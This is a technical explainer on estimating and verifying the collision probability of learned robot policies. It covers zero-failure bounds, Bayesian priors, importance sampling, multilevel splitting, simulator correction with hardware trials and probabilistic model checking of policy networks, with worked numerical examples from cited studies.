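The intervals in the last two rows are wide because their endpoints are calculated as if every transition probability were off in the same direction. For the overall collision probability, the direct count is clearly better. Intervals on the transitions are useful for questions the engineer can't answer by counting, such as the effect of a change to the robot. They also help when separate tests have measured some transitions much more precisely than others.

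The second method of Suilen and colleagues starts with a prior interval for each transition and a range for how many observations that prior is worth. The interval shrinks when new data agree with the prior and can grow again when the data contradict it, so the method suits a changing environment. The Hoeffding intervals lack this flexibility because they rely on all samples coming from one fixed distribution, but they come with a guarantee that the true model lies within them.

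Both methods assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. If the engineer leaves out the transition from Clear to Collision, the computed worst case doesn't include it. FACT's intervals have the same limitation. All these methods also rely on the Markov property when they treat each departure from a state as an independent trial. For the 95% to be meaningful for a robot, the engineer therefore has to first check the choice of states against the log and include rare transitions, even those with a count of zero.

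## What can be done when few episodes can be run

Most robot manipulation studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 hardware trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Even if none of those trials contains a collision, the zero-failure bound is between 7% and 14%. An engineer who can't run more episodes needs other sources of information, such as prior knowledge, the share of real tasks that begin in each situation, the failures of earlier policies, or a simulator. All of these require assumptions, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate too low without any sign of the error in the result.

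### What fifty episodes show by themselves

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, give each episode a robustness score, which is negative if the robot broke the safety rule and zero or higher otherwise. They run $N$ episodes from independently drawn starts and record the lowest score, $\rho^*$. They can then be at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ confident that a new episode has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of scoring $\rho^*$ or more.

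The lowest of 50 scores is outside the worst 5% of all possible episodes only if all 50 episodes are outside it, which happens with probability $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%. We can therefore be 92.3% confident that the lowest score is within the worst 5%.

In the experiment, a wheeled robot drives to a goal past a moving obstacle. If the two are on course to come within 0.4 meters of each other in the next second, the robot has to turn aside in a prescribed direction. The researchers ran the learned policy for 50 episodes in a simple simulation of the robot's motion. The lowest score was 0.221, so they could claim with 92.3% confidence that the policy keeps the rule in at least 95% of simulated episodes. Under this guarantee, up to 5% of simulated episodes could still score below 0.221, and the guarantee does not cover the hardware. The researchers also ran the policy on the Robotarium, a testbed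 of small robots that outsiders can use remotely, but only as a demonstration. One run there scored 0.114.

If only the sign of the score matters, this bound is equivalent to the zero-failure bound, and 59 episodes would raise the confidence to 95%. The score adds information when it measures a safety margin. If the smallest distance to an obstacle in 50 episodes was 30 centimeters, then at least 95% of episodes keep that distance, with about 92% confidence. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiment, positive scores measured progress and speed toward the goal, so the initial safe controller's lowest score of 0.276 doesn't show that it was safer than the learned policy.

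The test result is relevant only if the test episodes resemble those the engineer cares about. Krasowski and colleagues drew the starts uniformly, so their 95% confidence applies to uniformly distributed starts. It also applies only to a single test. Before training, they had enlarged the disturbances to the safe controller step by step until a test failed, and kept the largest range that passed. Each additional test gives an unsafe range another 7.7% chance of passing. They tested the learned policy separately, so the repeated tests do not affect its result.

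### Adding a prior

With a Bayesian analysis, the engineer can include what was known before the test. After 0 collisions in 50 episodes, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 5.7%, while a Beta(1,99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, gives 2.0%. However, the Beta(1,99) prior has an upper limit of 3.0% before the robot has driven, so the 50 episodes lowered it by only one percentage point.

A uniform prior becomes Beta(1,99) after 98 collision-free episodes, so anyone who starts from Beta(1,99) should have evidence equivalent to 98 such episodes. Earlier tests of the same policy version under the same conditions would qualify. Tests of an earlier version count for less, and a later section covers how to use them.

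The engineer can check a prior by calculating how likely it made a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Under Beta(1,99), the probability of three or more collisions in 50 episodes is 3.6%. If the robot collides three times, the prior was probably too optimistic. An engineer who looked only at the posterior mean could miss this, because it is an unremarkable 2.7%, compared with a raw frequency of 6%.

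The engineer can also use a range of priors, like the prior intervals that Suilen and colleagues place on transition probabilities. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use the same method, and it works for collisions per episode too. If the prior mean is $p_0$ and the prior is worth $n_0$ episodes, the posterior mean after $k$ collisions in $n$ episodes is

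$$\frac{n_0\,p_0+k}{n_0+n}.$$

The engineer gives a range for $p_0$ and for $n_0$ and computes the lowest and highest posterior mean. Suppose $p_0$ is between 0.5% and 2% and $n_0$ is between 50 and 150. After 0 collisions in 50 episodes, the posterior mean is between 0.25% and 1.5%, a slightly narrower range than before the test. After 6 collisions in 50 episodes, it is between 3.4% and 7.0%. This range is more than twice as wide as the one before the test, a sign that the data conflict with the prior.

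Zhao and colleagues propose using this widening as an alarm during a mission. An underwater vehicle might enter a large area of muddy water, where its usual transition probabilities no longer hold. If its sensors did not detect the mud, several ranges would widen at once. The researchers describe such cases but do not simulate them. In the mission they did simulate, conditions were the same as before, yet some ranges still widened during the first 100 steps because there was so little data. An alarm based on width would need a threshold that allows for this early widening.

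### Taking the worst prior that fits what is known

An engineer may be unable to justify a complete prior for a failure that has never happened. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from safety-critical software, requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure is impossible. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the highest posterior mean for the failure's probability.

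Let $\theta$ be the confidence that the failure is impossible. The worst prior then puts probability $\theta$ on a risk of zero and all the rest on a single risk $q$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-q)^n}\;<\;\frac{1-\theta}{\theta\,(n+1)}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{n}.$$

The worst value of $q$ is near $1/n$, because a much smaller $q$ would add little to the mean and a much larger one would almost certainly have produced a failure in the test.

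The table shows the method applied to 50 collision-free episodes. The expected risk is the probability that the next episode contains a collision, so it is lower than a 95% upper limit.

| Belief before the test | Expected risk before | Expected risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 1.9% |
| Beta(1,99) prior | 1.0% | 0.67% |
| 50% sure that collisions are impossible, worst case | 50% | 0.55% |
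| 90% sure that the risk is below 0.1%, worst case | 10.1% | 0.18% |
| 90% sure that collisions are impossible, worst case | 10% | 0.08% |

The figures meant to be conservative are the lowest in the table. The method assumes the worst about everything the engineer left open, but it accepts the engineer's stated belief without testing it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that development to a strict safety standard could support such a belief, but it is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence that a neural network will never drive into anything. The method seems better suited to narrow failures that the hardware makes unlikely, such as a motor exceeding a torque limit that a separate circuit enforces.

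A single failure shows that failure isn't impossible. The worst case then jumps to nearly 100%, because the remaining probability can be assigned to any value of $q$. The same happens if the engineer's only claim was 90% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. After a failure, the method therefore needs a more detailed belief to be useful.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an underwater vehicle that searches for a valve panel and turns a valve. In their Markov chain, the vehicle can enter a low-visibility state, where it has a small chance of catastrophic failure at each step. The researchers simulated all 50 missions in PRISM, using transition probabilities informed by an earlier underwater-robotics project, although the abstract mentions data from a real deployment.

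The true probability of catastrophic failure in low visibility was set to 1 in 100,000 per step. After 49 missions without such a failure, and with 90% prior confidence that it was impossible, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000. PRISM's formulas then put the probability of a catastrophic failure in the next mission between 0.08% and 0.16%, and the probability of completing that mission between 85.7% and 96.1%.

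The estimate was about three times too high, which is the safe direction, but this was partly because the belief was close to the truth. The formula implies that the 49 missions included about 1,300 steps in low visibility. If the true probability had been 1 in 10,000, the vehicle would still have completed that many steps without a failure 88% of the time. In those cases the estimate would again have been 3.2 in 100,000, three times too low. A uniform prior would have given about 78 in 100,000.

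Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues extended the method in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023). Their version handles events in continuous time, accepts any number of stated confidence bounds, and gives lower as well as upper estimates. The lower estimates make it usable for desirable one-off events, such as finishing a difficult task.

In one simulation, a vehicle inspected six mooring chains at a wind farm and cleaned them where necessary. Before each cleaning attempt, it checked which plans kept the probability of mission failure at or below 5% and could be completed with the remaining energy. At the third chain, every plan met both conditions before the first attempt. After two failed attempts, three plans no longer did, so the vehicle chose another plan and cleaned the chain successfully. The researchers assumed at least 88% confidence that the rate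 of catastrophic damage was below about 10⁻⁸ per unit of time. A few missions cannot test this assumption, so the safety result depends heavily on the judgment of whoever supplied it.

### Starting more episodes in dangerous situations

If most collisions begin in a few kinds of situation, it seems efficient to start most episodes there and weight the results by how often each situation occurs in use. Suppose 2% of the wheeled robot's real tasks start in tight spots. The engineer runs 250 episodes from tight spots and sees 25 collisions, then runs 250 from ordinary starts and sees none. The weighted estimate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0%, or 0.2%.

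The risk in tight spots is now known fairly well, with a 95% interval of 6.6% to 14.4%. Ordinary starts make up 98% of real tasks, and although none of the 250 tested led to a collision, the upper limit on their risk is still about 1.2%. They could therefore add almost 1.2 percentage points to the overall risk, six times the estimated overall risk.

For a joint 95% limit, the engineer can allow each group a 2.5% chance of error. The limits are then 1.46% for ordinary starts and 14.4% for tight spots, which combine to 1.7%. More than four-fifths of the combined limit comes from the ordinary starts, where no episode reached an unsafe state.

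At a collision risk of 0.2%, 500 episodes with a normal mix of starts would have produced about one collision, which gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the risk. Concentrating the episodes on tight spots therefore made the overall limit almost twice as high.

Targeted starts are still useful for finding failures to fix and for checking requirements that apply specifically to dangerous situations. The trials that Imrie and colleagues started near the obstacle serve this purpose. Targeted starts also help estimate the overall risk if other evidence indicates that the risk in ordinary situations is low, such as an analysis showing that the robot can always stop in time in open space.

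The estimate also depends on using the right shares of real tasks. If 10% of tasks start in tight spots instead of 2%, the estimate rises from 0.2% to 1.0%. The engineer can check the shares after release by logging where tasks begin, without needing any collisions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to starts that vary continuously, such as positions, headings and obstacle speeds. The engineer draws each start $x_i$ from a test distribution $q$ instead of the real distribution $p$ and corrects for the difference with a weight:

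$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,C_i,\qquad W_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the episode contains a collision and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ can produce every start from which the robot might collide.

Suppose the engineer picks a tight spot or an ordinary start with equal probability. The weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for tight spots and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for ordinary starts. If 5 of 100 episodes end in a collision, all from tight spots, the estimate is 5 × 0.04/100, or 0.2%. The usual normal interval runs from 0.03% to 0.37%, but it is this narrow only because no episode from an ordinary start ended in a collision. A single one would have added 1.96/100 and raised the estimate to about 2.2%.

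*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even with a great many runs. Its example has two separate failure regions, and the test distribution covers only one.

Suppose a legged robot receives sideways pushes whose strength follows a standard normal distribution. It falls if a push to the right exceeds 3 standard deviations or a push to the left exceeds 2, so the true probability of a fall is 2.4%. An engineer who knows only about falls to the right might center the test distribution on a push of 3 standard deviations to the right. About half of the simulated pushes then cause a fall, but the weighted estimate settles near 0.135%, about 18 times too low.

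The method remains correct on average because a strong push to the left still occurs about once in 3.5 million runs and carries a weight of at least 36,000. An engineer who does 10,000 runs will almost certainly see none, so both the spread of the weighted results and the estimated error will look small. No statistic computed from these runs would reveal the missing failures, but extra runs from the ordinary distribution would reveal them, since 2.3% of those runs would contain a fall to the left.

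A common safeguard is to draw a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the starts from the real distribution and the rest from the targeted one, so that no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses such a mixture to evaluate a policy for the four-legged robot Go2. The policy fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 simulated episodes, so ordinary sampling takes about 2,800 episodes per failure. Fifty ordinary episodes would contain no failure 98% of the time.

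The mixture limits how much one unexpected failure can change the estimate, but the engineer still needs enough ordinary episodes to find an unsuspected kind of failure. If $\varepsilon$ is 20%, only about 10 of 50 starts come from the real distribution. If the targeted starts miss a failure mode that affects 1% of real tasks, there is about a 10% chance of seeing it in those 10 episodes.

The weights also have to be known. The engineer can control $q$ in a simulator, but $p$ describes the real world. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) notes that in practice, nobody knows the real distribution explicitly and researchers can only approximate the simulator's. Approximate weights introduce an error into the estimate that more episodes will not remove.

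### Predicting failures from earlier policies

Importance sampling works well only if the engineer knows which starts are dangerous. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of a collision from start $x$. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the most precise estimate comes from a $q$ proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Suppose the wheeled robot's risk is 10% in tight spots and 0.01% elsewhere. Tight spots then account for 95% of its collisions, but the most precise test would begin only 39% of its episodes there.

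The function $f$ is unknown, and a good policy fails too rarely for anyone to learn it directly. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid for about 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. The finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so they learned a failure predictor from episodes recorded during training, when the policy was worse and fell more often. The predictor doesn't need to get the overall failure rate right. If the earlier policies failed 100 times as often from each start, $q$ would be the same.

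To choose a test start, the algorithm draws a start $x$ from the ordinary distribution and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, using the predicted $f$. It repeats this until it keeps one. The researchers compared how many episodes each method needed to estimate the true value within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

| Task | Ordinary testing | Testing guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
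| Simulated driving, collision with a wall | 11,000 | 750 |
| Simulated humanoid, fall | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The savings were larger for the easier problem of finding one failure. The guided search typically took 5 episodes instead of 1,000 in driving, and 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid. In another experiment, the researchers tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies. In ordinary testing, 36 never fell, so the results could not be used to rank them. The policy chosen with guided testing was more than three times as robust as the one chosen with ordinary testing.

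The method assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to the earlier ones. Training could remove the failures the predictor was trained on and introduce a new one, for example if the policy learns to drive faster and begins to skid on smooth floors. The predictor would then assign a low risk to starts that lead to the new failure, and the test would rarely include them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would often underestimate the risk in this case. The clearest warning is a collision from a start with a low predicted risk, because it has a large weight and changes the estimate abruptly.

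Uesato and colleagues also argue that their test must have covered the important failures, since missing some would have made the estimates vary widely. The argument holds for their experiment because they repeated the test many times and compared the results with a reference value from millions of ordinary episodes. An engineer who runs a single test has no such reference. They suggest also running ordinary episodes in parallel and using the estimate from those episodes if several end in failure, which at worst doubles the number of episodes.

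Arief and colleagues later addressed the risk of missing failures by computing an upper bound on the failure probability instead of estimating it directly. They train a classifier to mark a region that contains every failure, and use importance sampling to estimate how often real situations fall into that region. A poor classifier makes the region too large and the bound too high, but the bound is still valid.

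The guarantee requires that if the robot fails in one situation, it also fails in any more extreme one. This is plausible for braking, since a car that can't stop within 20 meters can't stop within 10 either. Learned policies may not always behave this way. A robot might refuse to enter a very narrow doorway but scrape the frame of a slightly wider one. If the engineer finds such a case, the upper bound no longer holds.

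Researchers are still working on error bounds for importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples. These methods are still mostly useful in simulation, because even the 15,000 guided episodes for the humanoid, at 20 seconds each, would take more than three days on a physical robot.

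### Splitting a rare collision into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting, also known as importance splitting, leaves the start distribution alone. It divides the way to a collision into stages that are each fairly likely, and multiplies their probabilities:

$$P(\text{collision})=\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}P(\text{level }k+1\mid \text{level }k).$$

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the version with fixed levels. The simulator saves its complete state whenever a run reaches the next level, and new runs start from the saved states.

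Suppose the levels for the wheeled robot are coming within 1 meter of an obstacle, coming within 30 centimeters, and colliding. Of 1,000 simulated runs, 200 reach the first level. The engineer starts 1,000 new runs from the 200 states saved there, and 100 of these runs reach the second level. Of another 1,000 runs started from those 100 second-level states, 50 end in a collision. The estimated probability of a collision in a run is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

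If the runs in each stage were independent, this estimate would have a relative standard error of about 18%. Direct simulation would need about 31,000 complete runs for the same precision. With 3,000 direct runs, the engineer would expect only three collisions.

The runs are not independent, because many share the same history. If 45 of the 50 collisions come from one of the original 1,000 runs, most of the estimate depends on that one run. The engineer can check for this by tracing the collisions back to the original runs, or by repeating the procedure with different random seeds and comparing the results.

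The choice of levels matters too. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes an importance function, which should give a state a higher value if the rare event is more likely from there. Distance to the nearest obstacle, a natural choice, can rank states wrongly because a fast robot 1.5 meters from a wall may be in more danger than a slow one at 50 centimeters. Most saved states would then come from slow approaches, and few copies would start from the more dangerous fast ones. Including speed in the function, for example by using the time to impact, would help.

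Splitting also requires randomness after the saved state, because with a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator, all copies would end the same way. Sensor noise or randomly moving people provide this randomness. A physical robot can rarely be restored to exactly the saved state, which includes its speed and the position of everything nearby.

According to *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015), it is easier to get useful confidence intervals with importance splitting than with importance sampling. Neither method is needed if the simulator is a Markov model small enough to check numerically. Numerical checking does not get harder when the event is rare (*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, 2024).

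### Correcting a simulator with hardware trials

A simulator can provide thousands of episodes, but its collision rate may differ from the robot's. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of hardware trials to correct the difference. The engineer reproduces each of $n$ real trials in the simulator and runs $N$ further simulations. With $Y_i$ as the real result and $f_i$ as the simulated one, the estimate is

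$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j.$$

Suppose the wheeled robot collides in 3 of 60 real episodes and in 5 of the 60 matching simulations. The simulator's rate is then too high by 2/60, or 3.3 percentage points. If 8% of 2,000 further simulations contain a collision, subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 4.7%.

Badithela and colleagues applied this method, which they call SureSim, to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. They repeatedly drew 60 paired evaluations from about 120 real objects and computed 90% confidence intervals for the average score.

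| Policy and starts | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Additional simulations | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | up to 700 | over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four start positions | 0.59 | over 2,100 | over 20% |
| Same policy, three easier start positions | about −0.05 | not decisive | none |

For the first policy, the interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of its 60 evaluations averaged five attempts on the same object, so a single test required 300 attempts on the real arm.

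More simulations eventually stop helping, because the correction still comes from only 60 pairs. In the second case, 500 additional simulations barely changed the interval. The engineer can tell early whether the method is worthwhile by comparing the variance of the differences $Y_i-f_i$ with that of the real results $Y_i$. If the differences vary more, the simulator is adding noise, as it did for the three easier start positions.

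The comparison is particularly demanding for collisions. Both results are either 0 or 1, so the simulator helps only if, roughly, its result differs from the robot's in fewer episodes than the robot collides in. In the example above, if the robot's 3 collisions occur in the same episodes as 3 of the simulator's 5, the results differ in 2 of 60 episodes and the simulator helps. If all the collisions occur in different episodes, the results differ in 8, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator, even though its overall collision rate looks reasonable.

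The method helps little when a test produces no collisions. If no collisions occur in 60 pairs of real and simulated episodes, the robot could still collide without a matching simulated collision in up to 4.9% of episodes, at 95% confidence. Running a million more simulations would not lower this bound.

The confidence interval also assumes that the paired and additional episodes come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had too few scanned real objects, so they took objects for the additional episodes from a public collection and removed those that did not resemble the real set. If the collection contained easier objects, the average would rise and the 60 pairs would not correct it. For a mobile robot, the engineer can avoid this by drawing all the episodes from one list of situations, then choosing at random which ones to repeat on the hardware. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026)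 follows this procedure for fine manipulation tasks. It reconstructs the real scenes as 3D models for the simulator and assigns about 90% of the permitted error probability to the correction, where the data are scarcest.

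## Computing the probability from a known environment model or the policy network

An engineer who has a model of the robot's environment can compute the collision probability instead of counting collisions, which avoids sampling error even when collisions are rare. But the model has to specify how the robot and everything around it can move, and with what probabilities. The calculation also has to be small enough for a computer to carry out, so engineers often compute only an upper bound on the probability.

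### Querying the policy in every reachable state

Gross and Spieker's method needs an MDP of the environment, the trained policy and a PCTL query. Starting from the initial state, it repeats three steps:

1. Pass the current state to the network, which returns a probability for each action.
2. For every action with a probability above zero, copy the possible next states and their probabilities from the MDP.
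3. Move on to a state it has not visited yet, until none is left.

This produces a smaller MDP that contains only the actions the policy can choose and the states it can reach. Weighting the transitions by the policy's action probabilities turns this MDP into a Markov chain, which Storm then checks. The method doesn't analyze the network's arithmetic, so it works for memoryless networks of any size.

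An earlier version of COOL-MC followed only the most probable action in each state. For a robot that draws its actions at random, this leaves out unlikely actions, even though the chance of taking one at least once grows over an episode. An action with a probability of 0.1% in every step occurs at least once in 18% of 200-step episodes.

A robot's policy usually acts on sensor readings rather than the full state. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, therefore uses a function that maps each state to what the policy observes. For the wheeled robot, this function would compute the laser readings at each position. If the readings are noisy, the engineer also has to average over the possible readings in each state.

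The engineer can label states by what the policy does in them, as *COOL-MC* (2026) does for managing platelet stocks. With a label for braking, the query `P=? [ !"brake" U "collision" ]` returns the probability that the robot collides without having braked first. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also removes one input of the network at a time and checks the chain again. On a robot, this procedure would show how much the collision probability depends on a single sensor.

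### How far exact checking scales

Gross and Spieker measured model sizes and total run times on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory:

| Benchmark and query | Most probable action only | Actions drawn at random | Whole environment, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, reaching the goal | 123 states, 2.5 s | 496 states, 11 s | 496 states, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber, ever colliding | 8,192 states, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 0.4 s |
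| Avoidance, colliding within 100 steps | 625 states, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 2.0 s |

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and the trained policy gets it across with probability 0.7 in either mode. The whole-environment query returns 1.0, which means only that some policy could always get the chicken across.

Storm built and checked the whole Avoidance environment in two seconds, so nearly all of the 1,325 seconds went into querying the policy and adding states one by one. Gross and Spieker suggest optimizing this step. With random actions, the chains had as many states as the whole environment. Networks of this kind normally give every action at least a tiny probability, so restricting the model to reachable states removed some transitions but no states.

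The number of states grows quickly with the number of moving objects. Avoidance has 15,625 states, or 25³, which is consistent with one agent and two obstacles on a grid of 25 cells. If so, a third obstacle would raise the count to 390,625 states, and the computation would take over nine hours at the same time per state.

If the engineer divides a 10-by-10-meter room into 10-centimeter cells and allows 36 headings and 10 speeds, the wheeled robot has 3.6 million possible states, which would take 32 hours at Crazy Climber's speed. Adding one person who can stand in any cell raises the count to 36 billion. The computed probability would also be exact only for the grid version of the robot, because real positions and speeds are continuous.

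Recent papers, including *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), have applied the same construction to new areas without removing this limit. The lowest collision probability that any policy could achieve is also worth computing if the environment is small enough. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* compares policies written by language models with such optimal values. If the wheeled robot's policy has a 6% collision risk and the best possible policy has 5%, further training can reduce the risk by at most one percentage point. Reducing it below 5% would require different hardware or an easier room.

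### Bounding the risk over boxes of states

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, an algorithm that works with boxes of infinitely many states instead of a grid of representative points. For each box, it computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within $k$ steps from any state in the box.

For example, the wheeled robot's policy might brake only when the robot is less than 0.6 meters from a wall. Given a box of states between 0.5 and 1.0 meters from the wall, MOSAIC must first determine where in the box the network brakes. It adds a layer whose output is negative where the network brakes and positive where it does not, then computes bounds on that output over the whole box. The robot brakes everywhere in the box if the upper bound is negative, and nowhere if the lower bound is positive. Otherwise, the algorithm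 halves the box and repeats the computation on each half.

Next, MOSAIC computes where the robot can go from each piece. If driving on moves it 0.3 meters, the piece from 0.6 to 1.0 meters leads to a new box from 0.3 to 0.7 meters. A box that overlaps a failure state counts as a failure, even if most of its states are safe.

Each box becomes a state of an MDP. The calculation doesn't record which piece of a box the robot is in, so the state has a choice for each piece. The model checker always takes the choice with the highest failure probability, so the result can't be lower than the true probability.

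Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on policies that balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The physics was deterministic, and the randomness came from a fault that executed an action twice with probability 0.2. With a horizon of seven steps, the pendulum's MDP had up to 160,000 states and its runs took about 50 minutes, while the cart's had up to 75,000 states and its runs took about 30 minutes. They then refined the pendulum model by splitting start boxes with a high bound and recomputing them. After 50 refinements, the model had about 225,000 states, and the bound had fallen to zero in more of the start region.

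### Policies that choose at random

MOSAIC requires a deterministic policy. For stochastic policies, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute a range for each action's probability over a box. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest scores of action $i$ in the box, the probability of action $j$ is at most

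$$\frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j}+\sum_{i\neq j}e^{l_i}}.$$

The lower limit comes from swapping the highest and lowest scores. Suppose the robot has two actions, "forward" with a score between 1 and 2, and "turn" with a score between 0 and 1. It then drives forward with a probability between 0.50 and 0.88. The formula printed in the paper has $1-l_i$ where $l_i$ should be, which can make the upper limit too low, so this step is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

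The algorithm splits a box until the probability range for every action is narrower than a chosen width. The resulting model is an interval MDP, whose transitions have ranges instead of single probabilities. An extension of PRISM computes the highest failure probability that these ranges allow.

Bacci and Parker compared rectangles with octagons, which can also have diagonal edges. To save time, they sometimes merged a new region into an earlier one that contained it.

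| Policy and horizon | Regions and permitted spread | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large start region, 20 steps | Rectangles, merging, 0.1 | 0.63 | 30 |
| | Rectangles, no merging, 0.1 | 0.006 | 91 |
| | Octagons, merging, 0.1 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Rectangles, merging, 0.5 | 0.62 | 29 |
| | Rectangles, merging, 0.33 | 0.084 | 85 |
| | Octagons, no merging, 0.33 | 0.031 | 152 |
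| Inverted pendulum, 6 steps | Rectangles, merging, 0.5 | 0.057 | 71 |

In the first benchmark, the policy must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle. In the second, a car must not overtake the car ahead, because that would mean a collision. The horizons are typically the longest the method could handle in three hours.

### Why a loose bound is not evidence of danger

The upper bound on the bouncing-ball policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state fell from 0.63 to 0.0 when the researchers used octagonal regions, which took only three more minutes of computing. The policy was safe in this model, but an engineer who read 0.63 as an estimate would have rejected the policy because of the shape of the regions.

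Rectangles give high bounds because they ignore how variables depend on each other. Suppose the wheeled robot is either 0.5 meters from a wall at 0.2 meters per second or 1.5 meters away at 1 meter per second. The smallest rectangle around these two states also contains the state where the robot is 0.5 meters away at 1 meter per second. No run reaches that state, but the calculation includes the collision that would follow. An octagon can exclude that state with a diagonal edge.

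More flexible shapes do not always give a tighter bound. On cruise control, with merging and a spread of 0.33, the bound was 0.47 with general polygons and 0.084 with rectangles. Bacci and Parker suspect that the polygons grouped large areas of the state space, which eventually overlapped the unsafe region.

If the upper bound is 0.63, the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.63. Showing that the policy is dangerous requires a lower bound or a run that fails, and this method provides neither. The engineer can look for a failing run by simulating the policy from the regions with the highest bounds. If none of the simulated runs fails, it makes sense to refine those regions before retraining the policy.

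A low bound is useful evidence only over its horizon. The wheeled robot takes ten actions per second, so seven steps last 0.7 seconds, while an episode lasts up to 20 seconds, or 200 steps. Covering a full-length episode would take 29 seven-step periods. Even if a bound of 0.031 held at the start of every period, adding the 29 bounds would only show that the risk per episode is at most 90%.

### What the network alone can show

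Some tools analyze the policy network without an environment model. They can prove, for example, that a robot never chooses to drive forward when its laser readings show an obstacle directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly wrong. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider these the most mature tools in the field, but point out that they can't analyze what happens over several steps.

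Related tools map all the inputs for which the network chooses an unsafe action. On one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method covered 90.5% of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

To get a collision probability from this set of inputs, the engineer needs to know how often the robot reaches them and what happens next. The size of the set is not enough, because if the wheeled robot makes a dangerous choice for 0.1% of all possible laser readings, it might never encounter those readings, or it might encounter them at every doorway. The map is still useful for choosing where to test or retrain.

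### Verifying local regions and weighting them by use

*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines proofs about small start regions with the probability of starting in each. The robot is a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that has to dock in a cage without hitting it.

At the local level, the method starts with an interval around one observed start, wide enough to contain the true position despite sensor error. It then computes a region containing every position the vehicle could reach in the next step, and repeats this for each step of the trajectory. If none of these regions touches the cage, every start in the interval is safe. If one does, a collision may be possible, or the region may be too large and include positions the vehicle can't reach.

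The computed regions grow because the tool, POLAR, approximates the network with polynomials and adds an error interval for each approximation. Dong and colleagues reduced this error for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A unit needs no approximation if its input is certain to be negative or certain to be positive. Using the polynomial only for the remaining units cut the average computing time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds and gave tighter regions.

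At the global level, the method averages the regions' failure probabilities, weighting each by how often the vehicle will start there. With a yes-or-no proof, the method sets the failure probability to 0 for a region verified as safe and to 1 for any other. Suppose the wheeled robot starts in open space in 90% of tasks, near furniture in 8% and in tight spots in 2%. If the proof succeeds for the first two groups and fails for the third, the risk is at most 2%. Splitting the tight spots into smaller regions might lower this figure.

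The weights have to match the way the engineer picked the regions. If the regions cover all possible starts without overlapping, each region's weight is the probability that real use starts there. If the engineer draws starts at random from real use, each sampled region should count equally, because common situations already appear more often in the sample. Dong and colleagues' formula weights each region by its probability density, so applying it to such a sample would count the frequency of common starts twice.

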